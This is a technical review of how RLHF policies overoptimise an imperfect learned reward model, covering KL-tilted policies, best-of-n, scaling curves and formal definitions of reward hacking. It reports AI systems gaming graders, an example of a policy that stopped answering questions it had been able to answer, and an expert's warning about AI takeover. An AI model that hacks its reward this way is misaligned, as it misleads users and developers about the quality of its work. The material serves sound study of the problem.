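# Formal analyses of reinforcement learning from human feedback with an imperfect learned reward

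## How is fine-tuning from human preferences written as an optimisation problem?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model, meaning it trains an already capable model further so that its answers suit the people who use it. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two, so developers collect many such choices, fit a second network (the reward model) to predict them, and train the language model to score well under it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit 2017 work by Paul Christiano and others with popularising the standard form of the method. By 2023, RLHF had become the main way to prepare large language models for release.

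The designers want to increase the true reward, r*, but training instead increases a proxy reward, r̂, which is the reward model's score. Measuring r* would take a careful human judgement of every response, which is too expensive during training. Experiments have found that r* tends to rise along with r̂ at first and then to fall. A body of mathematical work tries to explain when this happens and how bad it can get.

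The question has become more pressing as models have advanced. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported a concern that training rewards high scores and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised an interview from the following week in which Christiano said he expected better graders to help for the next few model generations, but did not give any single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

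### The three steps of training

Most of the theory starts from one short model of training, based on a procedure OpenAI used for its early instruction-following systems. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in three steps. First, about 40 hired contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a general text predictor, to imitate those answers. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs and fitted a reward model to them. Third, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to raise the reward model's score for its responses.

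The three steps used modest datasets of about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, respectively. The third dataset had no human labels, so every judgement of quality in that step came from the reward model. Even so, contractors preferred the largest resulting model 85% of the time when comparing it with the original GPT-3.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here the policy is the language model, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. The base policy, π₀, is the supervised model from the first step.

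### Why a whole response counts as one action

The theory mostly treats a language model's complete response as a single action, although the model writes it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and each token could be treated as an action. One reason is that the reward arrives only at the end. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), for example, a model summarising Reddit posts received a reward only for the entire summary. The other reason, which *Back to Basics* (2024) sets out, is that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the only randomness is in the model's own choices.

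The resulting problem is a contextual bandit, in which a learner sees a context, takes one action, receives one reward and starts afresh. Ouyang and colleagues described their training environment in these terms. The actions are all possible texts, an enormous set, but the distribution π(y | x) is well defined because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

The simplification fits a single question and answer, but it fits less well when a model runs tools or holds a long conversation, because the policy does not control the text that people and other programs supply.

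### From comparisons to a reward model

To learn a number from choices between pairs, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It puts the probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r*(x, y₁) / [exp r*(x, y₁) + exp r*(x, y₂)] = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Two equally good responses split the labellers evenly. A gap of 1 in reward gives the better response 73% of the choices, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

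Developers then choose the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. If y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l the one the labeller turned down, training minimises

−Σ log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))

over all recorded pairs. The loss is large when r̂ ranks a pair confidently in the wrong order, and close to zero when it ranks the pair confidently in the right one.

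Both formulas depend only on differences between rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the predicted choices. A reward model that scores every answer to a question three points too high therefore does no harm. Errors matter when they favour some responses to a prompt over others.

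In the Bradley-Terry formula, r* stands for whatever drives the labellers' choices, while in the definition of the true reward it stands for what the designers want. Most of the analyses assume these are the same.

Even then, r̂ can differ from r* for several reasons. A finite set of comparisons leaves random error in the fitted scores. The network may be unable to represent r*, however many comparisons it is trained on. Most of the compared responses come from the base policy or models close to it, so the comparisons provide little information about the unusual responses a policy may produce after heavy optimisation. Labellers also make mistakes, share biases and sometimes lack the facts needed to judge which response is better.

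Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and the choices of contractors held out of training with 70%. Compared with the agreement between contractors, the reward models were about as accurate as could be expected. But these figures are averages over typical responses, and a reward model with high average accuracy can still make large errors on rare ones.

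The resulting problem is overoptimisation, which means optimising the proxy past the point where the true reward peaks. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the policy really does get better at earning proxy reward, and the problem is what the proxy measures.

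### The penalised objective and its exact solution

Suppose a developer simply looked for the policy with the highest average proxy reward. That policy would always give whichever response the reward model scores highest, even if the score were a mistake. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

maximise over π: (average of r̂(x, y) for y drawn from π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

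The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a policy always gave one response, to which the base policy assigned probability 1/100, its divergence from the base policy would be log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

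β is the penalty per nat of KL divergence. Its inverse, λ = 1/β, is called the optimisation strength here and measures how hard training optimises the proxy.

KL divergence penalises large increases in probability leniently, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, the χ² divergence, which is based on coverage. Coverage, C, is the average under π of the ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x). When C is low, the base policy already produces most of what π produces, so data from the base policy are informative about π. The χ² divergence is C − 1, although some papers halve it. If a response's probability rises from 1 in 1,000 under π₀ to 1 in 10 under π, it contributes 0.1 × log 100 ≈ 0.46 to the KL divergence but 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the coverage.

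The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in an appendix. For a single prompt the argument runs as follows.

1. Put both terms under one average: the objective is the average under π of r̂ − β log(π/π₀). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − λr̂.
2. Because λr̂ is the logarithm of exp(λr̂), the expression to average equals log[π / (π₀ exp(λr̂))].
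3. The products π₀ exp(λr̂) do not add up to 1. Let Z(x) be their sum over all responses, and define π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(λr̂(x, y)) / Z(x), which is a proper probability distribution.
4. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_λ) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π_λ.

The best policy under the penalty is the tilted policy, π_λ, which *FestDPO* (2026) calls the "reward-tilted distribution". It multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by exp(λr̂) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At λ = 0 it is the base policy, and as λ grows its probability concentrates on the response with the highest proxy reward. A response that the base policy can never produce still has probability zero. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward, which let them train a policy without a separate reward model.

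Real training only approximates π_λ because the reinforcement-learning algorithm takes a limited number of steps and the network cannot represent every possible distribution. Results about the tilted policy describe the target of training, and a particular run may stop well short of it.

### A prompt with three responses

A small example shows the effect of tilting. Suppose a user asks why a short program crashes, and the base policy has only three possible responses. Response A finds the bug. Response B offers general advice that neither helps nor harms. Response C is a long, confident description of a bug that does not exist, and the reward model gives it the highest score.

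| Response | Base probability | True reward r* | Proxy reward r̂ | Tilted probability at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.516 |
| B (ordinary) | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.437 |
| C (exploit) | 0.01 | −1 | 2 | 0.047 |

The proxy is right about A and B but wrong about C. By the Bradley-Terry formula with the true rewards, labellers would choose C over A about 12% of the time, while the reward model predicts 73%. Such an error could survive training because, if contractors ranked nine responses to this prompt, the chance that C appeared among them would be under 9%.

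Tilting at λ = 1 multiplies the base probabilities by e¹, e⁰ and e² respectively. This gives 0.815, 0.690 and 0.074, and dividing these by their sum, Z = 1.579, gives the last column. The average proxy reward rises from 0.32 to 0.61. The average true reward also rises, from 0.29 to 0.47, because most of the probability that left B went to A.

At this strength, optimising a flawed proxy helps. But C is now almost five times as likely as before, while A is less than twice as likely, and each further unit of λ multiplies the odds of C against A by e, about 2.7. C also affects the two measures of distance differently. The tilted policy is only 0.15 nats from the base policy, a small move, while its χ² divergence is 0.38. C contributes 0.22 to the total coverage of 1.38, although it has less than 5% of the probability.

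### Best-of-n

Best-of-n optimises a proxy without training the policy. It draws n responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so n plays a role similar to that of λ. If F(y) is the probability that one draw scores at most r̂(x, y), and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly less, then all n draws score at most r̂(x, y) with probability F(y)ⁿ and strictly less with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. When no two responses have the same score, the probability of returning y is therefore F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

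Researchers often plot reward against KL divergence in order to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, and for best-of-n they have long used the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base policy can be derived from ranks. Let u be the fraction of base-policy responses that score below the chosen one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly with n, from 1.8 nats at 16 draws to 5.9 at 1,000.

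Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, not an equality as many papers had assumed. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the policy can never be more than log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the base.

The same gap appears with the three-response prompt. With n = 4, best-of-n returns A with probability 0.734, B with 0.227 and C with 0.039. The exact KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The formula's value is too high because four draws from three responses must contain a repeat, which adds no new option to choose from. Repeats are usually rare among long responses from a real language model. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is then close to exact, provided that n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1.

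## What happens to true quality as a learned reward is optimised harder?

In an early measurement, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarising policies against one reward model, varying the weight on the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, their quality fell below what the reward model predicted, and with the heaviest, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

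A few points like these show the shape of the curve, but fitting a formula to it takes many more judgements. Most later experiments have therefore used a model as the judge.

### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons and treated its score as the true reward. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. After setting aside 10% of these comparisons for testing, they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

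The experiments optimised using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning (RL) algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. PPO had no KL penalty except in one set of runs. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

### Two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score over the base policy as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. They used d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for RL, with the constants α and β fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. This β is not the penalty weight from the training objective.

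Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for RL.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is back to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(One figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

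For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain in gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. The gain falls back to zero at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion draws. With constants like these, a developer could easily overoptimise with best-of-n but could hardly push the gold score below that of the base policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The RL curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small distances. They tried a similar form with a finite slope, but it extrapolated worse to large distances. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score under either best-of-n or RL.

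Both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. For RL, the same α worked for every size, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. A smaller β lets a policy be optimised further against a larger proxy before its gold score declines.

These curves summarise data and are not theorems. The gold standard is also a model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues warned that the synthetic setting may be a poor guide to real ones because reward models resemble one another. If the gold model and a proxy overrate the same bad response, the gold score does not reflect the harm.

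### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size, and extra passes over the same data hardly helped. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. Averaged over reward model sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, although the constants varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size.

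Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and size mattered less than they had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both policies.

Runs with different KL penalty weights followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, so the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. A heavier penalty just made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve, which had a similar effect on the gold score to stopping early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might depend heavily on the training settings.

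### Why KL divergence cannot compare RL with best-of-n

At the same KL divergence, RL usually produced less improvement and less overoptimisation than best-of-n. This does not make RL safer, because KL divergence grows differently under the two methods. With best-of-n, it grows slowly, roughly as log n. PPO starts each step from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

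Some of that movement may be unrelated to reward. A policy that used to choose equally among 100 greetings and now always uses the same one has moved 4.6 nats, yet both scores may be unchanged.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, RL and best-of-n looked much more alike. RL at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human labellers judged PPO and best-of-n summaries to be of similar quality when their average proxy rewards were equal, although the PPO policy was further from the base.

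### Where the square root comes from

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short argument for the initial rise with √KL. Suppose the true rewards of the base policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let K be the KL divergence of a new policy. A standard inequality from information theory says that, for any t > 0,

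t × (gain in true reward) ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the tightest bound, shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K). When K is 2 nats, no policy can improve the average by more than two standard deviations, however good its reward model is.

The amount of data sets a second limit. The analysis assumes that each response has an independent reward, so M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses. This caps the gain at σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt. Real reward models generalise to responses outside their training data, which the analysis represents only crudely through p.

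To test the second limit, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws, and approximated the tilted policy by reweighting the same draws. A linear fit of the peak gold score against √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise and about 95% to 96% when they did. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted about equally well, so it is less certain that growth follows √log M exactly than that it is slow. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%.

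The two limits explain why true reward can rise and then level off, but not why it can fall. The proxy in their proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy never lowers the average true reward.

### Does the fall appear with people and newer models?

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) found the same fall with human feedback. Crowdworkers supplied the training comparisons and also judged the resulting policies. As optimisation increased under both PPO and best-of-n, the share of responses they preferred to those of a fixed reference model rose and then fell. The share did not fall when a single GPT-4 prompt replaced the crowdworkers in both roles. GPT-4 was much more consistent, with a measured variability of 0.1 against 0.35 for the crowdworkers, and the researchers suspected that inconsistent labels had produced a worse reward model. Inconsistency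 cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues saw the fall with gold labels that were fully consistent.

Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 check in which Bai and others split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and scored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

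*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the main trends with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall under PPO with another family of models. The pattern also extends to rubrics, written lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

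In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a plateau instead. They used RL with a KL penalty to train Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and took the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. Language-model judges from a different family agreed with that score on about 86% of pairs. Over 600 steps, the proxy score climbed steadily while the gold score levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score.

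Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty. Their results support this, since the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations in an exploratory run with a penalty weight of 0.001, but by at most 0.007 with weights of 0.01 and 0.05. The runs may also have ended near the peak of a curve like the one Gao and colleagues fitted for RL, which is very flat there. On that curve, a policy 20% past the peak in d (44% in KL divergence) has lost only 2% of the peak gain.

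The average can stay steady even when performance on particular tasks drops sharply. After RL against a Llama proxy, the Llama policies correctly answered 2% of a separate set of factual questions, down from 35% before RL. They left nearly all the others unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer.

The fall in true quality is harder to find with best-of-n. Wang and colleagues saw none up to n = 256, about 4.5 nats. Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, and still found the fall difficult to observe until they flipped 25% of the training labels. The fitted curve is consistent with these results. With a better proxy, true quality peaks at a higher number of nats, and each extra nat takes almost three times as many draws, so an experiment that shows no decline may have stopped too soon.

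### Which other findings have held up

Studies have continued to find that better reward models help. Wang and colleagues measured the share of the proxy gain at n = 64 that was not matched by a gain in the gold score. This share fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that write their verdicts as text, using a different training method and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of creative writing. Larger reward models generally led to better policies, even when the reward model was already bigger than the policy.

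The finding that policy size has a weak effect is less well supported. When Raychev and colleagues used a judge that reasoned before its verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and a 4-billion one near step 320, while smaller policies peaked near the end of training. With judges that answered directly, larger policies reached higher gold scores. The early peaks do not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL divergence rather than equal numbers of steps, but the number of steps also matters to someone deciding when to stop training.

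Evidence on the KL penalty is also mixed. Coste and colleagues removed overoptimisation under PPO with a penalty weight of 0.2, but the final policy performed considerably worse than it could have. This fits the comparison with early stopping, because a heavy penalty can halt a policy before its true quality peaks.

Gao and colleagues also used their RL curve to predict the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimisation. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gain is d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than from a single round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that overoptimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds, which agrees with the direction of the prediction.

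These curves don't show what kind of error makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues showed that if the proxy were the sum of a normally distributed gold score and independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would lag behind the proxy but never fall.

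## What decides whether more optimisation helps or hurts?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy exists whose gains never come at the expense of the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and unhackable if no change does. Developers would have little to fear from an unhackable proxy. A hackable one leads to reward hacking in the usual sense, where the trained policy earns less true reward than the base policy, only if training finds such a change and follows it.

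Their example is a robot that cleans a three-room house and has a true reward of one point per clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must either clean each room or leave it. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more proxy reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

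Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot may act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns 1.5 points of true reward and 0.5 of proxy reward. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point of each, so switching to the attic alone raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a policy may assign any probabilities to its actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward weights each reward by the policy's probabilities, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order.

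The prompt about a crashing program shows this. Suppose the reward model scored the good response A at 1, the ordinary response B at 0 and the misleading response C at −2, where the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. It would rank all three correctly. But a policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% has a true reward of 0.2 and a proxy reward of −0.2, while always giving B earns zero on both. Moving from the mixture to B therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. To rule out every such change, the proxy must equal the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus an amount that may differ from prompt to prompt.

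Useful unhackable proxies still do not exist if we consider only policies that earn nearly the highest proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones. Both sets contain regions in which every probability can shift slightly in any direction, which is all the proof requires. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that result, requiring that the policies not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with the true reward's ranking or reverse it.

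Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with high true reward and low proxy reward as a problem even if training would never reach it. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also considers the definition too restrictive and starts instead from the correlation between the two rewards. A useful analysis of a realistic reward model has to restrict either the policies that training visits or the errors that the reward model makes.

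### The slope of the true reward

KL-penalised training aims for the tilted policies π_λ, which form a single path from the base policy. Along this path, the slope of the true reward has an exact formula. Take one prompt, and let r̄_λ be the average proxy reward under π_λ. Differentiating π_λ = π₀ exp(λr̂)/Z gives

dπ_λ(y)/dλ = π_λ(y) × (r̂(y) − r̄_λ).

Responses with above-average proxy reward gain probability, and the others lose it. Multiplying by r*(y) and summing over all responses gives

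d(average true reward)/dλ = Cov_λ(r*, r̂).

Here Cov_λ is the covariance under the current policy. More optimisation helps when it is positive, meaning that responses that score above average on the proxy also tend to have above-average true reward. More optimisation hurts when it is negative, meaning that those responses tend to have below-average true reward. Replacing r* with r̂ turns the covariance into a variance, which cannot be negative, so more optimisation never lowers the proxy reward.

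The identity holds for any property of a response. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies it to the share of probability that falls on a set of problem cases. Reducing λ slows the drift towards those cases, but the drift is not guaranteed to stop unless the optimised signal carries information about them.

Because the covariance depends on the current policy, measuring it on base-policy responses gives only the initial slope. It must also be measured within each prompt. If easy questions get both better answers and higher scores, the correlation across prompts can be high even when the reward model cannot distinguish between two answers to the same question. Training cannot exploit that correlation, because the policy has no control over which prompts it receives.

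The KL divergence from the base policy has a similar formula. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that it grows at the rate λ Var_λ(r̂), so it never falls as λ rises. For small λ, it is therefore about ½λ² Var₀(r̂), while the gain in true reward is about λ Cov₀(r*, r̂). Eliminating λ gives

gain in true reward ≈ ρσ√(2 × KL),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy and ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. Aouad and colleagues' upper limit for normally distributed rewards was σ√(2 × KL), so near the base policy an imperfect proxy achieves a fraction ρ of it.

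A second identity gives the total change since the start of training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives it for any property of a response, and *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves an equivalent form for the true reward:

(average r* under π_λ) − (average r* under π₀) = Cov₀(r*, exp(λr̂)) / Z.

The tilted policy therefore beats the base policy exactly when the true reward covaries positively with exp(λr̂) among base-policy responses. At low λ, exp(λr̂) is almost linear in the score, and all responses affect the covariance. At high λ, the few highest-scoring responses dominate it. In the crashing-program example at λ = 3, the weights are 1 for B, 20 for A and 403 for C.

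Gans (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economics in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. Tilting improves welfare when the learned objective is stable and aligned with true quality, but can amplify the error when it is not.

### The example, optimised further

The table continues the crashing-program example beyond λ = 1, using the original proxy scores of 1, 0 and 2 for A, B and C.

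| λ | True reward | Proxy reward | Covariance | Correlation | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.187 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.136 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.82 | −0.007 | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.96 | −0.138 | −0.31 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1.31 | −0.433 | −0.78 | 1.56 |
| 4 | −0.29 | 1.62 | −0.458 | −0.94 | 2.64 |

The true reward peaks just before λ = 1.6, where the covariance passes through zero. Training past that point is overoptimisation. It becomes reward hacking at about λ = 2.7, when the true reward drops below its starting value of 0.29.

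The reward model stays the same throughout. At first, optimisation mostly moves probability from B to A. By λ = 3, B has only 6% of the probability, and further optimisation mostly moves probability from A to C.

A high initial correlation gives little protection, because a rare response hardly affects it. If C had a base probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the correlation would start above 0.9999. The true reward would peak above 0.99 near λ = 6.5, but by λ = 15 it would be −0.83. Making the exploit rarer allows more optimisation before the true reward starts to fall, but further optimisation still leads to the same final policy.

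### Errors that slow the gain and errors that reverse it

Suppose instead that r̂ = r* + ε, where the true reward r* has a normal distribution with variance σ² and the error ε is independent normal noise with variance τ². Multiplying a normal density by exp(λx) shifts its mean by λ times its variance and leaves its shape alone. Tilting therefore raises the average true reward by λσ² and the average error by λτ². The true reward's share of the proxy gain is

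σ² / (σ² + τ²),

which is the same at every λ. The formula ρσ√(2 × KL) is exact here, with ρ = σ/√(σ² + τ²). If both variances are 1 and the policy moves 2 nats, the proxy rises by 2.83 and the true reward by 1.41, against the 2 that a perfect proxy would have achieved.

Best-of-n splits its gain in the same proportion. The average true reward of responses with a given proxy score rises linearly with that score, so any method that selects higher scores also selects higher true rewards on average. This calculation underlies Gao and colleagues' result for such noise, so the decline in their experiments must have come from another kind of error.

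For tilted policies, the covariance formula identifies it. Write e = r̂ − r* for the error. Then

Cov_λ(r*, r̂) = Var_λ(r*) + Cov_λ(r*, e),

and the true reward falls only when the second term is negative and larger in size than the first. The reward model must overrate bad responses relative to good ones strongly enough to outweigh the real differences in quality. An independent error has zero covariance with r*, so it cannot make the true reward fall, whatever its distribution (heavy-tailed noise, for which Z can be infinite, is an exception).

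Best-of-n is more sensitive to errors in the proxy. Suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, cut off at six standard deviations to keep it bounded, and the proxy is perfect except that it adds a large bonus to 1% of responses. These might be the responses that contain a certain phrase unrelated to quality. The bonus is larger than any possible difference in true reward, so a response with the phrase always outscores one without it. With 20 draws, usually none contains the phrase and best-of-n returns the best response, so the average true reward is 1.54. With 100 draws, one or two often contain the phrase and best-of-n has to choose from those, so the average drops to 1.09. With 300 draws, it is 0.86. With 10,000 draws, about 100 responses contain the phrase and best-of-n returns the best of them, so the average recovers to 2.50.

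A tilted policy with the same proxy never loses true reward. Favouring the phrase moves it up to log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the base policy, but it still shifts probability towards better responses, both among those with the phrase and among those without. Results for one optimisation method therefore may not hold for another, even with the same reward model.

If, for a given prompt, the average true reward never decreases as the proxy score rises, the covariance cannot be negative under any tilted policy, and drawing more samples in best-of-n cannot lower the expected true reward. The proxy scores of 1, 0 and −2 meet this condition. They are still hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because the proxy and the true reward rank some pairs of policies in opposite orders, but neither tilting nor best-of-n moves from the policy with higher true reward to the one with lower true reward in such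 a pair.

### One turning point, or several?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied methods that draw several responses and use the proxy to choose among them. They listed four ways in which the average true reward might change as such a method optimises harder:

- it rises throughout;
- it rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking, although it need not fall below the level of the base policy;
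- it falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking;
- it falls from the start.

Their main theorem limits the possibilities to these four. For methods such as best-of-n, and for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but even as stated, the theorem allows steady improvement, so it does not make a fall inevitable.

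The theorem is worded too broadly, because it does not hold for every bounded true reward. If it did, a developer who saw the true reward start to fall could stop, certain that no higher peak lay ahead. In a counterexample, the base policy's responses are ranked by proxy score, and the true reward depends on the rank as follows.

| Position in the proxy ranking | True reward |
|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 0 |
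| From quantile 0.9 to 0.9999 | 1 |
| From quantile 0.9999 to 1 − 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Above 1 − 10⁻⁸ | 1 |

All n draws fall below a quantile q with probability qⁿ, so the average true reward under best-of-n is

0.9999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ + 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ.

Although the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average rises, falls and rises again as the number of draws grows. The average is about 0.10 for a single draw, 0.99 for 100 draws, 0.01 for a million and 1 for ten billion. The phrase example shows the same pattern with fewer draws and a less contrived error.

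The gap in the proof is its use of a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. Roughly, if a fixed function changes sign once, then by Karlin's theorem its average changes sign at most once as one moves through a suitable family of distributions. Khalaf and colleagues apply the theorem to the true reward multiplied by a term that depends on how hard the method optimises. Because that product varies with the amount of optimisation, it is not a fixed function, and the theorem does not cover it.

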